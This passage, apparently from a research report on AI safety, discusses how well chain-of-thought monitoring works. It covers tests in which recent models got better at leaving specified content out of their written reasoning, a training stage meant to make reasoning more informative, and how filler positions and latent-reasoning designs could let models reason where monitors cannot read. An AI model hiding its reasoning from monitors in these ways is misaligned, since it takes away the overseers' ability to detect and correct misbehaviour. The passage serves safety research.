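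More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that frontier models had little ability to control their written reasoning on request. AISI's later tests weaken this reassurance, because recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content. These models still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour would be hard to hide or would require long reasoning.

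Developers may also be able to restore some of the informativeness that written reasoning loses during training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose written reasoning earlier training had made less informative. However, this stage does not stop a model from also reasoning in its activations.

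Redundancy could help or hinder monitoring. If filler positions hold many copies of the same result, probes can recover the hidden reasoning more easily, provided the noise in their readings is not shared across positions. But if those extra positions make a model's unwritten reasoning more reliable, the model depends less on written reasoning that a monitor could read. For now, a transformer's fixed depth offers some protection by limiting how many sequential steps it can take without writing anything down, but designs such as Coconut and CODI would remove that limit.
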